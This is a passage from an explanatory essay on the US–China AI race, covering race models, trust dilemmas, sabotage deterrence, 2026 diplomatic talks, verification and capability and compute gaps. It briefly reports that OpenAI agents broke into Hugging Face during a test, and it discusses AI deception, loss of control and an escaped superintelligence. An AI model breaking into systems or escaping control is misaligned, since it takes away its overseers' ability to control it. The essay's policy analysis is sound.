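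Exporting a model is less certain to spread its developer's values. The Action Plan calls for American open models "founded on American values" and for government tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. But Michael Depp, also of CNAS, suggested supporting groups that retrain Chinese open models to remove the propaganda and censorship. If they can do that reliably, a country can use a Chinese model without accepting Beijing's account of history. A country could also retrain an American open model to remove whatever values the lab had put in.

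Aschenbrenner's argument about values is that AI might let a dictatorship last forever. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. A ruler with millions of obedient robots and AI that checked every citizen for disloyalty would not have that problem. Aschenbrenner wants people to remain able to discover that they were wrong, and his argument does not depend on American values being correct.

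This is perhaps the best moral reason for wanting democracies to stay ahead. But a democracy that used AI to watch all its citizens would create the danger it had raced to prevent. Amodei's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance is therefore more consistent with his support for beating China than his critics suggest.

### Time for safety work

Supporters of the fourth argument want a lead partly so that the United States can give up some of it to make AI safe. Aschenbrenner expected that controlling systems smarter than people would raise hard technical problems, and that the leader might have to pause for six months at a critical moment or move much of its compute from improving AI to making it safe. He thought fear of China would make this impossible with a two-month lead, but that with a two-year lead the United States could "cash in" part of it.

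Amodei reached a similar conclusion in his January 2026 essay. He thought that denying China chips and chipmaking tools could hold it back for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully.

Aschenbrenner saw little hope in negotiating a slowdown first. If a few months could decide the race, either country could secretly restart its programme and win before the other noticed. He proposed that the United States wait until its victory was clear and then offer China a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

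The argument holds only if the leader is willing to stop. American labs also compete with one another, so a one-year national lead does little to reassure a company whose nearest rival is in the same city. Someone, presumably the government, would have to make them all slow down together. The Action Plan contains much about removing regulation but, at least in its statement of purpose, nothing about when the country would be far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. The argument also depends on safety researchers being able to use the extra time well. Dubach reviewed Aschenbrenner's forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and judged that later research on deceptive behaviour by AI models had weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

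Supporters of this argument should be willing to say how large a lead is enough. Once the US has that lead, moving faster to extend it adds risk without adding any benefit they want.

### What the companies want

Amodei draws on all four arguments. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits with a growing number of countries that supported it. In December 2026 he still held that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

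OpenAI has mostly used competition with China to ask the US government for help. It was already urging more government investment in 2024, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted. In March 2025, it sent the White House proposals for the Action Plan, asking for federal rules to override state AI laws and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted works. It warned that without that freedom, Chinese developers would have data that American ones lacked, and the race would effectively be over. In a second submission that October, OpenAI asked the government to help the country add 100 gigawatts of electricity capacity a year, noting that China was building power plants far faster.

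These requests would all help OpenAI's business even if China had no AI industry. They may still be justified, and a shortage of electricity could limit American compute. But the copyright request would also take bargaining power from American writers and publishers, and citing China does not settle whether that is fair.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also says he wants America to stay in the lead, but he would sell more chips to China. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports his argument that Chinese companies will come to depend on American chips if they can buy them. Otherwise, he argues, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the money and experience to improve until it can compete with Nvidia around the world. Huang accepts that national security requires some limits. China is barred from buying Nvidia's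 most advanced chips, but Trump allowed sales of the less advanced H200 in December 2025.

Nvidia has an interest in this conclusion, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar et al., 2026) estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military.

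Kuiken and Leland Miller, members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, replied to Huang's argument in early December that China still cannot make enough chips to meet its own demand. If so, imported chips add to China's compute now, while any help to Huawei from a ban would come later. The strength of this reply depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. If the critical period is the next two or three years, as Amodei believes, it makes little sense to sell China compute to weaken Huawei in 2035. Huang's concern about losing the Chinese market carries more weight if AI is a long industrial competition like the one the 2021 commission described.

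### A six-month lead and a four-month test

Suppose an American lab has a model six months ahead of anything in China, and a proper safety test would take four months. If American work stops during the test and China keeps up its pace, the lead falls to two months.

A government that mainly wanted military strength would ask how soon it could use the model. If it takes two years to build the model into weapons and train crews, the test can run during that time without delaying deployment. Commanders would want the results anyway, because an unreliable weapon may be worse than none. But if the model could cripple China's military networks as soon as it was finished, the government would be tempted to use it untested.

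A government that believed AI progress compounds would want the model to start work on its successor on the first day. If capability doubles every two months, pausing for a four-month test would cut the American advantage from eightfold to twofold. Officials would therefore test the model while it worked. By the time they had the results, it would have been designing new systems for four months, and any fault they found might already be in those systems.

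A government concerned with standards would see the delay as a minor commercial problem. It could encourage the lab to sell last year's model cheaply in the meantime. The new model would still reach customers two months before a Chinese equivalent, and a good test result might help sell it to cautious allies. Officials would worry more if a Chinese company offered a slightly worse model for a tenth of the price.

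Only a government that wanted the lead for the sake of safety would be certain to stop and run the test. But a six-month lead is small. If the model failed and repairs took another three months, China would be a month ahead. No one can measure the lead exactly, either, and if it was really three months, the test alone would use it up. This government would therefore have good reason to tighten security and chip controls well before the test, to try to extend its lead toward the two years that Aschenbrenner considers healthy.

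## The case against treating AI as a race

Supporters of the race want a lead partly because it would give the leader more time to work on safety. Opponents think that competing for the lead could instead make AI less safe. They object to treating superintelligence as a prize for whoever builds it first, because that gives each side a reason to take risks it would never take without a competitor. Most of them accept that China is a rival and have no objection to American companies doing well.

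### A lead of 0.2

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

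A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, e, is how bad each team thinks it is for the other to win, so a team gets 1 − e if its rival builds a safe AI first. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. If the follower holds back, the leader wins, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower on average. The follower therefore holds back as long as

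s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or more simply s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so under Armstrong and colleagues' formula it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.4, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.2, and would do so because a nearly one-in-five chance of success is better than losing, which gets it nothing. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The follower could still overtake at just under 0.2, but letting the leader win is worth 0.2 to it (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try.

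The follower never actually overtakes in this model. The leader runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster only because the follower could.

This partly supports the case for staying ahead, because doubling the lead to 0.4 helps exactly as much as halving the enmity. But some ways of extending a lead, such as cutting off a rival's chips or promising "dominance", may also increase enmity, and if the lead and the enmity both double, the leader is no safer than before.

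The model's oddest result is that more information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to 67 per cent, because teams cut their precautions when they can see that their capabilities are close.

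Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot. In it, every team has the same enmity and knows how safe its own system is. The model also has no spying, sabotage or war, and nobody can measure the real gap between the United States and China on its scale. A more serious problem is that a disaster in the model is never worse than losing to a hated rival, when most governments would surely prefer defeat to the extinction of their own people. The percentages are therefore illustrations, but a small lead over a bitter rival does leave little room for caution.

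### When a pause is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes the assumption about disaster. It models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause to make the technology safe. If a racer wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can far exceed the value of a safe win.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence can be built, their formulas imply that a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. When the loser keeps some of the benefits (a winner's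 advantage of 0.7 instead of 1), these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

So a pause can be self-interested. However, the model is biased toward pausing because it assumes that a pause removes the danger completely. It also matters how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is growing stronger, citing opinion polls, statements by scientists and government action since 2023. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The evidence Roussel and colleagues cite provides little information about the views of the people now in charge in Washington. President Trump's view is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

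### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that motivate a race to superintelligence also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Unless both hold, there would be little reason to race.

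If Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence would cancel out their nuclear weapons, they would have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. The United States could avoid this danger in only three situations. China might not have noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The project might be secret, which is unlikely given the electricity, chips and staff it would need. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave the United States a safety margin. Better security could stop China from erasing the American lead by stealing the research, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

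If AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, people would also be more likely to lose control of it. Such an advantage would require a very sudden jump in capability, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Methods for controlling AI are least likely to keep up with a sudden jump. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

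Even if the system remained under control, the company, agency or project leader in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress and the courts as over China. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race in order to protect democracy from an AI-backed dictatorship, but a rushed and secret project might produce one in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating even if the other cooperates. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

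| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the US, 2 for China |
| **The US races** | 2 for the US, 0 for China | 1 for each |

With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. Even poor inspections could provide that much confidence. But the result depends heavily on scoring being left behind at 0, only slightly worse than a race between both sides. If being left behind is scored at −20, the United States needs to be at least 72 per cent confident that China will hold back. Aschenbrenner, who thinks the survival of the free world is at stake, would presumably choose a number like that.

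Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision if it reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent. The dispute is therefore about whether an agreement could do that.

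Katzke and Futerman's argument also has little force against people who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as the 2021 national security commission did. They accept that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warns against a bid for permanent superiority. Schmidt had earlier chaired the commission that urged America to win the competition. Like Katzke and Futerman, the three expect countries to interfere with a rival's project, but they think the threat of interference could keep the peace.

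Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tries to build an AI capable of dominating the others must expect them to disable the project, for example by hacking it, so no country tries. They say they are not advocating attacks on AI facilities. They believe this kind of deterrence may soon exist anyway and want governments to make it stable.

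The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an ordinary commercial data centre and one training a superintelligence may look alike from outside. China could therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would end a rival's programme. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could often resume after a breakdown. Bombing the data centres would be more effective, but it would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that might look harmless. The critics Rendall and colleagues cite include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

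Deterrence of this kind would also require AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. Most people who worry about China want American labs to improve their security, and a lab that is hard to steal from is probably also hard to sabotage. If one country began securing its labs first, the other might attack before it lost its deterrent. The plan is more convincing as a warning that rivals will respond to each other's progress than as a way to keep the peace.

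### Whether talk of a race creates one

In a 2026 book chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the picture of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Rendall and colleagues, some of these actors probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and can profit from the policies they recommend.

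Talk of an AI race could start a real one, even if the talk began as an exaggeration. American officials who believe they are in a race will promise to dominate AI and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese leaders may see this as proof that the United States means to use AI against them, and may start a crash programme in response. Americans would then cite that programme as the reason they had to race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, talk that raises enmity between the teams from 0.5 to 1 halves the leading team's safety level, even though neither team's capability has changed.

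This argument applies whether or not China is already racing, because talk of a race may provoke China to start or to race harder. But the argument would be much weaker if China's leaders had decided to pursue superintelligence for their own reasons, since changing American language would then have little effect. Opponents of a moratorium point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan is not a national programme, but it is evidence that people outside America also talk this way.

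American policy also fits poorly with the idea of a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has adopted the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales. If it were convinced that the first superintelligence would decide the fate of the world, it would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips needed to build one.

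### What the talks of 2026 produced

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted to end export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to restart them, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The American goals were modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

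Officials met in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. At the summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses the term "AI".

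The governments did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would have to tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). For example, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing, or how soon, if they had broken into a Chinese company instead. A warning could still be valuable, because Chinese officials might otherwise mistake an accident for an American attack.

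By November the plans had become more ambitious. Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before their release and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days later neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

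As Bessent described it, the promise is much weaker than the limit Anthropic wanted in its contract. A general could approve an operation, send out fully autonomous drones, and still keep the promise. Neither country has agreed to let the other verify even this promise.

The talks have not slowed AI development or ended the competition. The week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China kept talking anyway, which is some evidence that the two governments can compete over chips and still cooperate on accidents. The Carnegie Endowment recommends keeping these subjects apart. It opposes trading chips for Chinese promises on safety and considers a grand bargain to end the competition neither realistic nor desirable.

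### China's proposals for the rest of the world

China would prefer to settle many of these questions in larger international bodies. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It called for keeping AI under human control and giving every country an equal right to develop it, and it opposed exclusive blocs and technological barriers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

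These proposals appeal to countries that have no frontier lab and fear depending on American companies. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing was also courting such countries with open-source AI at the time of the September talks. The proposals also serve China's interests, because a rule against technological barriers would mainly restrict American export controls. They offer much less to someone worried about superintelligence, since they set no limit on how powerful a model may be and give inspectors no right to enter a Chinese data centre. A global organisation could still help countries share safety standards, but stopping a race would require commitments from the few countries able to take part in one.

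### How anyone would check

An agreement to limit superintelligence would require each country to check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that this can be done, because the largest AI projects need enormous amounts of electricity and huge data centres that satellites can see. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices built into the chips could provide further evidence. No single method would have to be perfect, because a country that cheated would have to get past all of them.

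But a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the computers inside a data centre are training a forbidden model or answering questions from millions of customers. To find out, inspectors would need access to the chips or to records of their use, and that could expose trade secrets or military work. Countries often refuse arms control because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance can also show an enemy where to strike.

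Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would largely avoid this problem, since countries could keep its development separate from ordinary civilian AI. That seems too hopeful, because the labs build their most advanced systems as general-purpose products and the military buys versions of the same models. A limit on the compute used to train any single model would be easier to check than a ban on "superintelligence", but it would also restrict commercial products.

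The opportunity may not last, either. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which inspectors could not count from space. An agreement based on large data centres might work for some years, but something else would have to replace it later.

Inspections could also backfire in the way Armstrong and colleagues describe, if they showed two rivals that their models were almost equally capable. Inspectors would reduce this risk by reporting only whether each country was keeping to the limit, not how capable its models were.

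### If only one side holds back

The most common objection to these arguments is that a country that holds back helps rivals that don't. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

The model by Roussel and colleagues gives this objection considerable support when the two countries are level. With the same settings as before, if both race, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If the United States pauses alone, its chance of winning drops to 18 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12 per cent.

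The objection is right about a close race but much weaker when one country is far ahead. If the United States would win 90 per cent of the time when both countries race, pausing while China continues reduces its chance to 67 per cent but also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the United States does better by pausing.

Most opponents of racing propose a pause that both countries would observe and verify, so that neither has to rely on the other's goodwill. If China refused or cheated, the United States could resume development. It would lose some time, and the longer the cheating went undetected, the more it would lose. That risk is the best argument for working on inspections before either country agrees to stop.

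Some forms of restraint are much less demanding than a pause. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. The United States was safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not start a war, whether or not it trusted Soviet leaders. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control, since a superintelligence that escaped in China would also endanger Americans. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better weapon. American officials would have to decide which methods to share, as they once did with the locks.

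## How close China is and what it is trying to do

People who want the United States to win the AI race fear that China could overtake it, while many of their opponents doubt that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably seven to nine months behind the best American models on the market. The aims of China's leaders are harder to establish, because the evidence is mostly plans, speeches and purchasing notices.

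### The gap between the best models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American companies made every top-scoring model, and Chinese models took seven months on average to reach the same level. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones and found that the open-weight models lag by four months on average. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so China may have narrowed the gap early in the year.

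The scores are approximate. Epoch AI put DeepSeek-V3.2, a leading Chinese model from December 2025, at 144.6, with a plausible range of 141 to 147. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152, with a range of 149 to 157. The real difference could be anywhere from two to 16 points.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar result when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, judging it about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

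DeepSeek's own results had put V4 only about two months behind, mostly because the company chose different tests. V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another computer language, V4 scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. Private tests are a better check on ability because developers cannot prepare for questions they have never seen. But outsiders cannot inspect them, and CAISI works for a government that wants American models to come out ahead. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. However, CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing V4's results, which makes deliberate bias less likely.

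The gap between American and Chinese AI seemed to vanish in July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. RANE (2026) reported that the model ranked third in the world, slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combined nine tests. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

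By December no Chinese model was in the top ten. The best of them, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 on the same index, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The gap was four points in January, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the change, because Artificial Analysis made the index harder in between. The new version gives 60 per cent of the weight to unpublished questions and 55 per cent, with some overlap, to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent. The harder test explains why the best Chinese score in December was ten points below the 57 that Kimi K3 scored in July (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Still, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, apparently on the new version, as American companies released one model after another. In November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*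 (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

### Why the measures disagree

The Chinese model Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up with American models in building web pages but to be far behind in mathematics. It came first in a web-page coding ranking in which people choose between the work of two models. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent.

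Rankings based on people's preferences tend to make the gap between American and Chinese models look small, because most users ask questions that several models answer well. Stanford University's AI Index concluded in April that the gap had "effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today (2026). The figure comes from Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. A percentage means little on Arena's scale, but with ratings of about 1,500, a 2.7 per cent lead is roughly 40 points, so users would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. This fairly describes how the models feel to use, but a government cannot use it to judge which model could design a weapon or find a flaw in a bank's software.

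Unreleased models also make the lag hard to measure. The July rankings left out Mythos, which Anthropic had shared in April with selected partners, mainly technology and security companies, but had not released to the public. Most estimates of the lag compare release dates. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January, tests it for five months and releases it in June, while a Chinese lab finishes an equally good model in June and releases it in July. The lag would be one month by release date but five months by completion date. Chinese labs may also hold models back, though a company that is behind has good reason to release quickly. The lead that matters in a race to superintelligence is the lead in internal models, which nobody outside the labs can measure.

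Hacking tests suggest a gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models that the general rankings missed. In July, British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to fully compromise. K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a second test, which asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results reflect what the labs have rather than what the public can use. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

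A model well behind the frontier can also be dangerous. In a controlled experiment described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back.

### Chips and money

China is much further behind in compute than in models. Published figures for its share range from under 4 per cent to 15 per cent because they count different things:

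| What Epoch AI counts | China's share | What the figure misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute that has ended up in each country since 2022, from customs records and domestic production | About 10%, against 72% in the US | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips and rented ones |
| Performance of known AI computer clusters in May 2025 | 15%, against about 75% in the US | Clusters that nobody has publicly identified, and everything built since |
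| Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026, as a share of Nvidia's | Under 4% | Imported chips and those of other Chinese makers |

The missing chips could be significant. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres in late 2025. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Even if offshore data centres and smuggling doubled what Chinese companies own, their share would be only about a tenth of the world's total.

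Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's best chip is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's output for the year would equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

The main obstacle to making advanced AI chips in China is memory. Each chip needs stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects it to use up this year. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. By then the memory supply should have improved, and the processors' weakness will matter more. Export controls prevent Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced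 chipmaking machines. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until at least 2030. SMIC also has little spare capacity. Its most advanced stable production line was running at more than 93 per cent of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

These estimates compare the chips' specifications. The gap is probably wider in practice because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of each chip idle, but Huawei partly compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system. Chinese companies have begun to train large models on domestic hardware. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

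American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, 23 times as much as their Chinese counterparts, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. This overstates the gap because much Chinese investment comes through state-backed funds. Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on AI data centres, with at least 80 per cent of the technology coming from Chinese suppliers. But China can build the data centres much faster than it can make the chips for them.

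### How Chinese developers keep up

China has perhaps a tenth of the world's compute, but it can stay within a year of the leader because training one very good model takes only a small part of its supply. American labs also use much of their compute to serve customers, and published research spreads quickly. The US government objects to another way to catch up, distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

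On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies described distillation as the "core" of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. The companies allegedly reached Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers. The agencies called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation.

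Some distillation certainly happened, but the advisory is weaker evidence that it was the core of the companies' work. It gives only a total of "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), with no logs or breakdown. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. A small amount of distilled data can still be very valuable, because a few hundred thousand well-chosen examples can teach a model to reason through a problem.

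Some of the dates are also wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The advisory also links Kimi K3 to data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, less than seven weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot must have done most of K3's basic training before then, so it could have used Fable's data only to improve a model that was already largely trained.

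For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. They also warned that relying too heavily on this method, known as distillation, could stifle original work. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

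The second judgment fits the evidence better. Distillation cannot easily explain why K3 beat the model it was supposedly distilled from at web-page coding, or how Chinese developers train large models on unfamiliar chips. But it helps explain why Chinese developers have stayed close behind without taking the lead, since distillation helps most when the model being copied is stronger. Cutting off access to American models would presumably slow Chinese developers, though it is unclear by how much. The gap widened in the autumn after the advisory, but American models were also improving unusually fast.

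American companies borrow from Chinese ones too, building products on their open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). They generally have permission to do so, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is itself legal and common. When American officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments.

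### Superintelligence or "AI Plus"

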